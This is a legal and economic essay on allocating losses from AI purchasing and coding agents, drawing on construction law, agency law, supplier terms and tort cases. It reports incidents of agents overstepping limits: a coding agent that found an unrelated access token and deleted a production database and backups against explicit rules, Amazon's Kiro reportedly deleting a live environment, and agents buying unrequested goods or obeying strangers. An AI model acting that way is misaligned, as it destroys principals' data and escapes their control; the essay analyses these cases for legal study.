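Economists call this residual liability, meaning liability for the loss that remains when everyone has taken as much care as they should. *Sharing Residual Liability*, by Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), treats it as a separate choice from primary liability, which gives people a reason to take care. This separation helps with AI agents because the supplier can have the duty to run the $1 check while the owner bears the $24 of expected loss that the check doesn't prevent.

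The main reason to leave the residual loss with the owner is that he decides how many formulas to write and how much money depends on each one. If a formula's remaining risk costs him $24, he may name a result instead, or order smaller amounts more often. The reason to give the loss to the supplier is that a supplier can spread losses over its customers. A firm with 10,000 formulas in use would expect to pay for about ten undetected mistakes, a total of $240,000, and could plan for that. A small shop might not survive one such mistake. Pardolesi and Tassone report that Calabresi counted the cost of bearing risk separately from the cost of accidents and their prevention, and thought manufacturers could in effect insure their customers through prices. An owner who can buy insurance elsewhere has less need for the supplier to provide it.

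### Whether liability improves instructions

The third premise holds only if owners respond to the threat of paying. A check that costs $30 and catches 60% of mistakes is worth running only when the expected loss exceeds $50. At the lower error rate assumed earlier, one in a thousand, the expected loss is only $24, so a sensible owner would skip the check with or without liability. Most everyday prompts probably have even less at stake.

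Owners also have to know in advance that they would pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that making the cheapest avoider liable can fail when neither party knows the other's costs, because neither can predict whom a court will hold liable and each may take too little care. In the case of the wrong sales figure, an owner who put his chance of bearing the loss below about 21% would skip the $30 check, although it would save $144. The uncertainty hardly affects the supplier, because its $1 check is worthwhile even at a 0.5% chance of having to pay for a unit error.

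This gives the construction rule an advantage that the table's figures don't include. An owner can tell from his own words whether he fixed the quantity, but he can't easily tell what checking it costs a software company. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer regulation, with fines for anyone who fails to take the required care, whether or not an accident follows. For purchasing agents, a regulator could require suppliers to include the $1 check and fine those that don't.

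To predict the outcome, the owner has to know what the agent will treat as binding, and often he can't. OpenAI changed its rules on suspect instructions between 2025 and 2026, so the same wording could have been binding for one agent and advisory for another. A court can avoid some of this difficulty by asking what a reasonable reader would have understood, regardless of what the agent did, but that doesn't help an owner who wants to prevent the loss.

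The supplier can easily help him by having the agent restate the instruction: "I'll order exactly what your formula gives, even if it looks high." *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* suggests testing a specification by giving it to two engineers or two language models and checking whether their programs behave the same way. If one model orders 2,800 units and another orders 400, the instruction needs rewriting. A business could run this test before using a formula in every branch, though few people would do so for a single order.

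A more serious problem is that if a supplier never pays when its agent follows the formula, the $1 check saves it nothing, so it has an incentive to leave the check out. In theory, owners would solve this by paying for better agents. An owner who expects to lose $126 a formula should be willing to pay up to $102 for a check that reduces his expected loss to $24. But he would have to know which agents run the check. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that buyers have little information about an agent's abilities before they use it, especially in a new setting.

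If the supplier paid only when its agent noticed the mistake and kept quiet, it could avoid liability by selling an agent that noticed less or logged less. The Texas duty to disclose avoids this problem if it also covers defects that ordinary diligence would have revealed. An equivalent rule for AI agents would leave the owner with the loss from a method he prescribed, unless the agent failed to tell him about a defect it noticed or should have noticed. If the agent did tell him and he insisted on the method, he would bear the loss.

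Liability can also make instructions worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if responsibility depends on control, people can escape it by not controlling their AI programs. Under the construction rule, an owner could delete a useful formula, write "keep the shelf full", and leave the supplier to pay for the mistakes. A supplier could shift the cost to the owner by refusing to start its agent until the owner had filled in a box marked "reorder formula". Every order would then follow a method the owner had prescribed, even if he would have preferred to leave the choice to the agent.

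Neither trick would always work. The owner can share what he knows without making it binding, by calling it a rough guide, and the supplier can charge more for an agent that has to choose the quantity itself. A court could also treat a formula suggested in the supplier's form as the supplier's own. Still, these tricks are a reason not to let the whole loss depend on who wrote the formula.

### Agency law as a model

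Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, looks like a more obvious source of rules for AI agents than construction law, and legal scholars have given it far more attention. Kolt finds it useful for identifying problems. A human agent has to tell the principal facts they would want to know, interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes ask for clarification. An agent that followed any one of these duties would have saved the lettuce. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing these duties would work on software. An AI agent doesn't by default care about money or prison, and it can act too quickly for anyone to supervise. It also tends to fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and bonuses and fines do little to correct incompetence.

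Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, likewise oppose applying agency law directly. They treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to satisfy it. One way is to build limits into an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. In the stock order example, a wholesaler's API could refuse any order above 800 units until the owner approved it himself, which would work even if the agent saw nothing wrong with the formula. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic than Kolt that existing controls and better training can meet that specification. But if the wholesaler's API has no such limit, someone still has to bear the loss.

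The most pessimistic of these assessments comes from Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, who identify three obstacles:

- **There is no single principal and agent.** The companies that train, host and adapt the model all shape what it does, as well as the user.
- **AI agents can't fulfil an agent's duties.** Those duties are loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.
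- **Nothing holds the AI agent to account.** It has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and it is hard to prove which company caused a failure.

These obstacles weaken the construction analogy less, because the construction rule divides a loss between a customer and a business and doesn't require the AI agent to be loyal or afraid of anything. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and has to pay the $50 difference. An AI agent has no money, so a company has to bear its share of the loss. Construction is similar, since contractors are usually companies too, and they answer for the work of people and machines that could never pay for a burst sewer.

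It is difficult to decide which company should pay. Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, but these can be different companies. A three-person startup may have left out the stock check, while the only firm that could comfortably pay is the developer of the underlying model. The owner could claim from the startup that sold him the agent, and the startup could try to recover from the developer if the model was at fault, much as a contractor does with a subcontractor. But this doesn't help the owner if the startup is insolvent.

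The obstacle about duties matters for the exception that makes a supplier pay when its agent should have spoken up. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before complying with a stranger's request, then complied anyway. They argue that since an AI agent has no independent reason to be careful, a duty of care "becomes a design specification that the Principal or provider must anticipate". For the stock order, somebody therefore has to tell the agent to compare the order with what the shop can sell. The supplier can do that once for all its customers, which is another reason to make the supplier pay if it doesn't.

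Cheong and colleagues also object that no professional standard exists for a careful AI agent, and that benchmarks rank models without setting a standard for acceptable conduct. A court would therefore struggle to decide what an agent should have noticed in an unfamiliar job. But purchasing is familiar work, and a competent clerk would notice the difference between fourteen weeks and two. Courts could hold agents to that clerk's standard until a better one developed.

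Any of these models is harder to apply when several parties instruct one agent. Courts in construction cases classify the term that caused the loss, and the same approach works for some AI agents. Suppose the owner wrote the faulty formula, but the builder had given the agent a standing instruction to "never query a customer's formula". That instruction disabled a check that would have caught 90% of such mistakes, so it raised the expected loss from $24 to $240. A court could reasonably put most of the loss on the builder.

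The owner may never learn that the second instruction existed. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user sees only a purchase within his $500 limit. An earlier version of Desai and Riedl's article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), notes that people can often detect a breach of an explicit limit just by observing the agent, but may be unable to tell whether it exceeded its implied authority.

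Training is even harder to trace because it isn't a written term. Cheong and colleagues suggest keeping records of who shaped an agent's behaviour, and shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. In the stock order, a supplier that couldn't produce its standing instructions and the agent's log would have to pay unless it could show in some other way that the owner's formula alone caused the loss.

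Other scholars would rely on the ordinary law of accidents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) would let some victims take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence, for instance when a model clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safe performance. These proposals fit the case of the investor's agent, which bought 72 eggs nobody had asked for, better than they fit the lettuce case. The agent in the lettuce case did as it was told, so a court would still need some way to weigh the fault in the instruction against the agent's failure to question it.

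### When the principal set only a result

Under the second half of the conclusion, the supplier pays when the owner said only "do not run out, do not over-order". The case for this is strong if the agent then invents the formula with the unit error and buys 2,800 units, because the supplier's product chose the method and the owner had nothing to check until the order had gone out.

The supplier's design also determines how much risk the agent takes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers who design how an agent makes decisions are responsible for not exposing its users to unreasonable risks. It also suggests that an agent can harm its user by taking risks in a way the user doesn't endorse. A supplier might prefer its agent to overstock, because customers complain more about empty shelves than about discarded stock. A shop owner who lost money that way would have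 a fair complaint even if each order had been defensible on its own.

But the supplier shouldn't pay for every disappointing result. If it has to pay for spoiled goods but not for missed sales, it will build an agent that orders too little. If it has to pay for both, it has the right incentive, but it also has to pay whenever customers buy a little more or less than expected. It would then be insuring the shop against ordinary changes in demand, and would have to charge for that insurance.

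A sensible default is for the supplier to pay when its agent chose a method that a competent purchaser wouldn't have chosen. But agency law expects more of agents with special skills, and Kolt warns that a similar rule for AI could discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents, leaving the work to smaller firms whose products are less reliable. A supplier can still promise more than competence. If it guarantees "no more than 2% spoilage", it takes on the risk of missing that target even when its agent performs competently, much as MT Højgaard took on the risk that the design standard was wrong, and it can price accordingly.

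## Losses that fall on the person who gave the instruction

The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft make the customer responsible for what the agent does, and none of the three companies offers shop owners anything like a spoilage guarantee. The owner would bear nearly all of the $24,000 loss whether he wrote the faulty formula or the agent invented it.

### What suppliers' terms provide

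OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section on agents that applies to both consumers and businesses. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. They must also supervise it, which includes "setting clear instructions and appropriate limits". For purchases, they must give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts and take any errors to their bank or payment provider.

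Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make US users responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does for them beyond answering. Users accept that actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they shouldn't rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Since the wholesaler doesn't accept returns, the owner would have to check the order before the agent sent it, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

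Microsoft (2025) added terms for actions and shopping to its consumer terms for Copilot, its AI assistant. Office Watch reports that customers are responsible for any action Copilot takes and that Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind. TechRound adds that outside merchants sell and ship the goods, and that Microsoft doesn't process the payments. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, which cover digital wallets for agents, make users responsible for their agents' omissions as well as their actions. The user is therefore responsible when an agent fails to mention an obvious defect, whereas a contractor in Texas who fails to mention one may have to pay for that failure.

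The terms also limit what a supplier pays if it is at fault, and some include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses:

| Terms | Warranty | Cap on what the supplier pays | Indemnity from the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer (2026) | None, where the law allows | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Only from businesses, for outsiders' claims |
| OpenAI, business (2025) | The service will match its documentation | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | For outsiders' claims over the customer's applications, content or misuse |
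| Anthropic, US consumer (2025) | None, where the law allows | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | For any losses related to the customer's use |
| Anthropic, UK consumer | Only the rights that the law guarantees | 6 months' fees or £100, whichever is greater, with exceptions | No equivalent clause |

If the owner pays $20 a month, he could recover at most $120 under Anthropic's US terms and $240 under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), or 0.5% and 1% of his loss. He would need a valid claim to recover even that. Anthropic excludes liability for direct and indirect losses, and OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses and lost profits.

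Businesses get slightly more protection. In its May 2025 agreement for business customers, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation, but not that they would meet the customer's requirements. OpenAI's indemnity in that agreement covered only intellectual property claims, so it could help a shop accused of copying a photograph, but not one with 2,400 spoiled units. A newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

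### When the customer set only a result

If the owner wrote the formula, he pays under both the suppliers' terms and the American construction rule. The outcomes differ if he wrote only "do not run out, do not over-order" and the agent made up the bad formula. A contractor would be liable for its own choice of method, but the suppliers' terms still leave the loss with the owner.

Leaving the method open may even weaken the owner's position under the terms. OpenAI requires "appropriate purchase guidance", and it could argue that seven words about empty shelves and over-ordering don't amount to guidance. In construction, a customer who says less about the method usually passes more of the risk to the contractor, but an owner who does the same with an agent may be neglecting his own duty under the contract.

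In Spearin's case, the customer gives the warranty to the contractor. Suppliers of agents disclaim any promise to the customer that their service is fit for its purpose. So the owner could still be responsible for his formula, while the supplier promises him almost nothing.

He would also struggle to argue that the disclaimers are too vague. The Army's note about the hangar doors failed as a disclaimer because it never clearly warned that the design might not work, whereas Anthropic warns directly that actions may go wrong.

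OpenAI's promise about documentation comes closest to requiring a particular result. If the documentation said that the agent checks every order against the goods' shelf life, and the agent didn't, a business customer could claim that OpenAI had broken the contract. The cap would still normally limit the claim to a year's fees.

A supplier could promise more. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products, found no supplier that accepted defined duties such as care, obedience and disclosure. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

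### Limits on disclaimers

Consumer law can override some of these terms. Anthropic's terms for UK consumers acknowledge that paying subscribers have a right to a service of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. The company can't exclude that right, and the £100 cap doesn't apply to it. Anthropic also accepts responsibility, subject to the cap, for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or breach of contract.

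These rights partly restore the distinction between method and result. Suppose a parent tells a shopping agent to keep two weeks' worth of baby food in the house, and it buys fourteen weeks' worth because it confused days with weeks. The parent has a good argument that the service wasn't fit for purpose. The argument is much weaker if the parent supplied the mistaken calculation and the agent applied it correctly, unless a reasonable shopping service would have questioned the quantity.

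None of this helps the shop owner much, because Anthropic's UK consumer terms forbid business use and exclude liability for lost profits and lost business. If he signed up as a consumer to save money, he may have broken the contract simply by using the agent for his shop.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the November 2025 terms of six AI services from the perspective of a consumer in the European Union. All six made the user, not the provider, liable for the service's outputs, and all six let the provider change the service without notice. The researchers consider such terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, because an output depends on the provider's model and hidden instructions as well as on what the user typed. This is a legal argument, not a court's finding, but it applies more strongly to agents, because an agent can spend the user's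 money before the user has seen any output.

Contracts also pass the risk from one party to the next. Stern and Greenwood found in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that many model developers put a great deal of liability on the companies that build purchasing agents, sometimes without a cap. A startup that promised the shop owner compensation might therefore have to pay it without recovering much from the developer. This gives the startup good reason to shift the risk to the owner, who can't pass it on to anyone else.

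According to IMDA, members of Singapore's working group also feared that every company in the chain would rely on disclaimers until the burden reached the end user. They asked whether there is a point at which a company should be responsible for a bad outcome even if it had warned that the outcome was possible. Singapore already has two statutes that restrict disclaimers in some cases, and the group left the wider issue for further study. In the meantime, it thought developers shouldn't overstate an agent's reliability and then disclaim responsibility in broad terms.

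The owner can do very little with a warning that agents "may take unexpected actions". A more useful warning would be "this agent does not check whether your formula makes sense".

### The deleted database

The standard terms also don't distinguish between bad instructions and disobeyed ones. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, seems to have disobeyed its instructions.

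On April 24, 2026, PocketOS's coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Bubbles, the agent's login details didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also worked for deleting live data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the backups in the same volume.

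In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". He also published the agent's explanation. According to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions.

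That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent made the deletion. IMDA points out that a model generates such accounts as text, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. But the rules existed whether or not the agent's account is accurate, and nobody suggests that Crane's company asked for the deletion.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task, but PocketOS's instructions would be a poor excuse for that mistake. The old rule about unclear orders protects an agent who interprets them reasonably, and no competent engineer would interpret a routine test job as permission to delete a live database. Similarly, a construction contractor who departs from the plans can't blame them for the consequences.

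PocketOS and its customers, which are car rental businesses, bore the immediate loss. The outage lasted 30 hours, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), although full reconstruction was still expected to take weeks. Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect.

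The agent's disobedience doesn't settle how to divide the loss among the three companies. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it, Cursor supplied the agent that used it, and Railway let one request destroy the data and the backups. Railway may have been the cheapest cost avoider, since a short delay before deletion would have protected every customer. But under terms like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the customer is responsible for the agent's actions even when the agent violates the customer's explicit instructions.

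### Kiro and "user error"

Amazon blamed an outage involving its coding agent, Kiro, on the user, who was an Amazon employee. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

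Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and that the same trouble could have occurred with any developer tool. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false.

The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since Kiro could have chosen a destructive method that succeeded only because somebody had given it too much access. Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval and that Amazon made such reviews mandatory only afterwards, which it says is hard to reconcile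 with blaming the user. The new rule suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in its procedures, but a procedure that lets one employee make a dangerous mistake doesn't necessarily mean the agent is at fault.

Amazon's complaint of "user error" was about permissions rather than a bad instruction from the engineers. Wang and colleagues describe the task as fixing a bug, which specifies a result but not a method. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose deletion as the method. Giving it broad permissions did not amount to telling it to delete anything. Under the construction rule, the contractor would normally bear the loss from a bad choice of method, though a customer who carelessly gave the contractor broad access might share it.

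The "user error" label made little difference to who bore the loss at Amazon, because Amazon made the agent, employed the engineers and ran the service. Its customers temporarily lost access to a spending tool. But Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also sells the agent, Kiro, by subscription. If the same thing happened at a subscriber's company, "user error" would be an argument for leaving the whole loss with that company.

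### Mistaken purchases

An owner who can't recover his money from the agent's supplier might try to cancel the purchase or reverse the payment. The two are separate, because a bank can make a valid payment under a contract that a court later sets aside.

US contract law sometimes releases a buyer who made a mistake. According to Stern and Greenwood, the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make a material difference to the buyer, and the buyer must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the seller must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A wholesaler that had sold the shop 400 units every fortnight for two years might well have reason to suspect that an order for 2,800 was a mistake. But the owner wrote the formula, so a court could easily decide that he bore the risk.

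When both sides use software, it is harder to say what the seller knew. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the programmer hadn't known of any mistake when he wrote the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised a mistake.

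The dissent's test would help the shop owner more, because a wholesaler's ordering software could accept 2,800 units without anyone noticing. But an order seven times the usual size is far less suspicious than a price 250 times the market rate, since the shop might have promised lettuce to a festival.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted, may also protect customers. Stern and Greenwood read section 10 as letting a customer reverse an agent's mistaken purchase if the agent gave the customer no way to prevent or correct the error. Contract terms, including a supplier's disclaimer, can't remove this right. Stern and Greenwood recommend showing customers each order before it becomes final, because a customer who could have corrected an order and didn't has arguably accepted it.

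The section may not cover the stock order. It covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 2,800 for 400 into a wholesaler's automated order form. The shop owner made his error when instructing his own agent, which sent the wholesaler exactly the order his formula required. If a company owns the shop, the section may also not apply because a company isn't an individual.

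A business can also negotiate a right to cancel. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases weekly and agrees with its sellers that it can reverse them within a week. Lettuce spoils quickly, so a lettuce wholesaler would probably refuse a week but might accept an hour.

### Authorised payments

To reverse the payment itself, the owner would usually need to show that it was unauthorised. Mrs Philipp's case suggests that in England a mistaken instruction doesn't make a payment unauthorised. The owner's position is less clear because, unlike her, he never approved the amount, but the agent did follow his instruction to buy whatever the formula gave.

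A user has a better argument against bearing a loss when the agent disobeyed the instruction. One investor authorised his agent to buy the items on his list, but it bought 72 eggs, which weren't on the list. The seller could reply that the investor had given the agent the means to pay, and that a seller had no way to know what was on the list.

Some retailers have tried to settle in advance whether a customer authorised an agent's purchase. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that Target's terms treat an agent's purchases as "authorized by you". It adds that the US rules on disputed card payments were written long before software agents could shop, and that courts haven't tested them on a customer who willingly gave an agent authority. A retailer's terms don't necessarily determine what "unauthorised" means in a statute, but the retailer can cite them when a customer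 raises a mistaken purchase with the bank, as OpenAI tells its customers to do in its terms.

Payment systems for agents can at least record what the user agreed to. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* gives Google's protocol as an example of the technology behind purchasing agents. The version Google first published, in September 2025, had two main kinds of signed record. A "cart mandate" lists the exact goods and price the user has approved. An "intent mandate" describes what the user wants and sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for purchases the agent makes while the user is away.

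The cart mandate resembles a prescriptive specification, because the agent can't change the basket without new approval. The intent mandate is closer to a performance specification, because the agent chooses what to buy within the limits. The match isn't exact, because a spending limit restricts the agent without describing a result, and an intent mandate could include the owner's formula, which would fix the quantity without showing him the total.

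With a $5,000 limit, the agent could buy the 400 units the shop needs for $4,000 but would have to ask the owner before spending $28,000. If it paid anyway, the owner would have clear evidence that he hadn't authorised the payment. With a $30,000 limit, set high to allow for festivals, the $28,000 order would go through, and the record would be evidence against him.

A cart mandate would show him "2,800 units, $28,000" before he paid, so he would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. But if he approves carts as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, he will still buy all the lettuce, and there will be a signed record that he agreed to the purchase.

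## Harm to third parties

Suppose the shop also sells smoked salmon, which keeps for fourteen days. The owner mixes up his units again and tells the agent to print use-by dates fourteen *weeks* after delivery. The agent prints the labels as instructed. Six weeks after a delivery, a customer serves a pack to a dinner guest, who is hospitalised with food poisoning.

The guest didn't write the instruction, buy the agent or accept anybody's terms. If she sues, the owner can reply that a competent agent would have questioned the label, and the supplier can reply that its agent did what the owner told it to do. Each reply might succeed in a dispute between the owner and the supplier, but it is much less clear why either should count against the guest.

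### Why the contract doesn't bind outsiders

Under the doctrine of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, and only they can enforce it. IMDA points out that outsiders therefore can't usually enforce the protections that companies agree among themselves. But privity also helps the guest, because the supplier's terms with the owner can't cancel a claim that she has against the supplier. Those terms make the owner responsible for what his agent does, and they may let the supplier recover its money from him afterwards. The guest is also not a party to the implied warranty of specifications, which is a promise from a customer to a contractor.

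Under the old privity rule, an Illinois contractor whose careless work injured a stranger generally owed the stranger nothing once the customer had accepted the work, because the two had no contract. The courts made exceptions for things like explosives and poisons. A 1916 New York decision, *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, extended the exception to any product that would endanger life if made carelessly, and Illinois abandoned the general rule in 1965. An injured outsider can now sue for negligence, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, not on what anyone promised.

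Following orders is a weak defence against such a claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas recalled the case of Captain Little, who seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy that went beyond what Congress had authorised. In 1804 the Court held that Little had to compensate the ship's owner, although he had acted "with pure intention". Whether the Navy should reimburse Little was a separate matter between him and the Navy.

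### Building to someone else's design

Instructions still matter, because a contractor who relies on plans that look sound may not have been careless. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Hunt v. Blasius* (1978). A car had left Interstate 55 and hit the post of an exit sign, killing two people and seriously injuring three. Fosco Fabricators had made the posts from steel and set them in concrete, exactly as the state required. The claimants argued that Fosco should have used its own judgment and fitted posts that break away on impact.

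The court held that a contractor "owes no duty to third persons to judge the plans" it has agreed to follow, unless they are so obviously dangerous that no competent contractor would follow them. Nobody had alleged that the plans for the sign were that dangerous. The rule comes from a comment on § 404 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American accident law. Illinois courts still use it, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Contractor's Reliance on City's Design Specifications Defeats a Premises Liability Claim* (2023).

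The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Bloemer v. Art Welding Co., Inc* (1994) better shows how much the defence covers. The detergent manufacturer Lever Brothers had designed three-storey tanks for its St. Louis factory, and three other companies built and installed them. Lug nuts originally held the access doors shut and limited how fast they could open, but Lever Brothers later switched to quick-release handles. In 1987 two of its workers were cleaning a tank that had clogged and filled with water. One turned a handle with a metal pole, and hot water gushed out and burned them both.

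The workers said the builders should have added a window, a drain valve or a safety latch, or at least given a warning. The court ruled for the builders because the workers had to prove that the design was obviously bad, and they couldn't. The builders weren't in the business of designing such tanks and didn't know how Lever Brothers planned to clean them. The planned procedure didn't involve filling the tanks with water. Since the builders had no duty to evaluate the design unless it was obviously bad, they had no duty to warn about it either.

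The workers also argued that the builders could have added the safety features without breaking their contract. A similar argument succeeded against MT Højgaard, which could have built a stronger joint and still complied with its contract. The Missouri court rejected the workers' argument because it considered only whether the builders had departed from the plans. The court might have decided differently if Lever Brothers had relied on the builders' design expertise.

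The salmon label probably falls within the exception for obvious danger. Anyone competent to label chilled fish would know that fourteen weeks is far too long and that the mistake could make somebody seriously ill. Unlike the tank builders, the supplier can't easily plead ignorance, since it sells an agent whose model was trained on a lot of text about food. If it markets the agent as a stock manager, the owner has also relied on its expertise.

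Suppose instead that the owner specifies fourteen days, which was right for the old brand of salmon, but he has switched to one that keeps for only seven. Nothing the agent can read mentions the change. The supplier then has a good defence, and the guest would have to seek compensation from the owner.

American courts don't agree on how much a contractor's expertise should affect its liability. *Federal Court Rules Spearin Doctrine Contractor Immunity for Defects in Owner's Design* (Corey, 2017) describes a Louisiana shipyard whose foundations settled because the columns in its design were the wrong length. The shipyard argued that the contractor, a specialist in ground engineering, knew or should have known about the defect. A federal appeals court rejected this as too broad a duty. Under Louisiana law, a contractor loses its protection only if it has "justifiable reason to believe" that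 following the plans would create a hazard. The court's example was electrical plans that exposed workers to dangerous voltages. But the shipyard was suing over its own design, and a third party injured by such a hazard would have a more sympathetic claim.

Courts also disagree about whether the defence applies to strict liability, or liability without fault. The Missouri court allowed it there too, and quoted a federal court's view that "logic forbids" holding a non-designer liable for a design. MGC Law's *It's All in the Details* lists New Jersey, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin among the states that refuse it. Strict liability concerns the condition of the product when it leaves the manufacturer, so in those states it doesn't help the manufacturer to show that it behaved sensibly. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the plaintiffs sued on strict liability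 alone and argued that the defence therefore did not apply.

### The helicopter's escape hatch

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a defence for contractors who build to the US government's design, with an extra condition that bears directly on whether an agent should speak up. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. The escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. His father sued Sikorsky, which had built the helicopter, and a jury awarded him $725,000 in a general verdict that covered both the hatch design and a claim about a faulty repair.

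By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that state law can't make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The Court sent the case back because it wasn't clear whether the appeals court had left to a jury what a jury should decide.

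Justice Antonin Scalia explained that without the warning requirement, a manufacturer would have some incentive to keep quiet about a danger, because telling the government might disrupt the contract and silence would cost nothing. Suppose a warning carries a 10% chance of losing a contract worth $1 million in profit, an expected cost of $100,000, and the hatch carries a 20% chance of leading to a $725,000 award, an expected cost of $145,000. If the defence is unconditional, the manufacturer saves $100,000 by saying nothing. If silence forfeits the defence, the manufacturer saves $45,000 by giving the warning.

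The incentive depends on what the manufacturer actually knows, so it encourages manufacturers to flag problems but not to look for them. A supplier could respond by building an agent that detects fewer problems. A rule that makes suppliers pay only when their agents detect a problem and don't report it has the same weakness.

The Court also considered a stricter rule from another appeals court, which would have required a contractor that had taken a real part in the design to warn of the risks in time, tell the government about other designs it reasonably knew of, and get clear permission to continue. The Court didn't adopt it because its own rule was meant to protect the government's discretion over military designs. The stricter rule looks more useful for a purchasing agent. An agent that says "Fourteen weeks is unsafe for smoked salmon. Did you mean fourteen days?" tells the owner about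 both the risk and the alternative.

Neither version includes a warning to the person who gets hurt. Sikorsky's defence depended on what it told the government, and the copilot had no say. The government was also immune from suit over its choice of design, so a successful defence could leave his family with nothing. A shop owner has no such immunity, so the guest can still sue him if the supplier escapes liability by having warned him. That won't help her if he has no money or insurance.

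A private owner's consent should also count for less than the government's. Scalia was protecting the discretion of officials who have to trade safety against combat effectiveness, and a grocer's decision to sell old fish doesn't need that protection. If the owner answers a warning with "print it anyway", the supplier would be unwise to rely on § 404, because the test there is whether a competent contractor would follow the instruction at all. Warning the owner transfers the risk of wasted lettuce fairly well, but it doesn't protect a customer who buys unsafe salmon and never received the warning.

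### Contractors who depart from their instructions

In *Hencely*, decided on April 22, 2026, the court kept *Boyle*'s three conditions but refused to extend the protection to contractors that disobey. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The Army's contract and security rules required Fluor to supervise Nayeb and escort him around the base. The Army found that Fluor had let him take tools he didn't need, which he used to build the bomb, and had lost track of him for nearly an hour.

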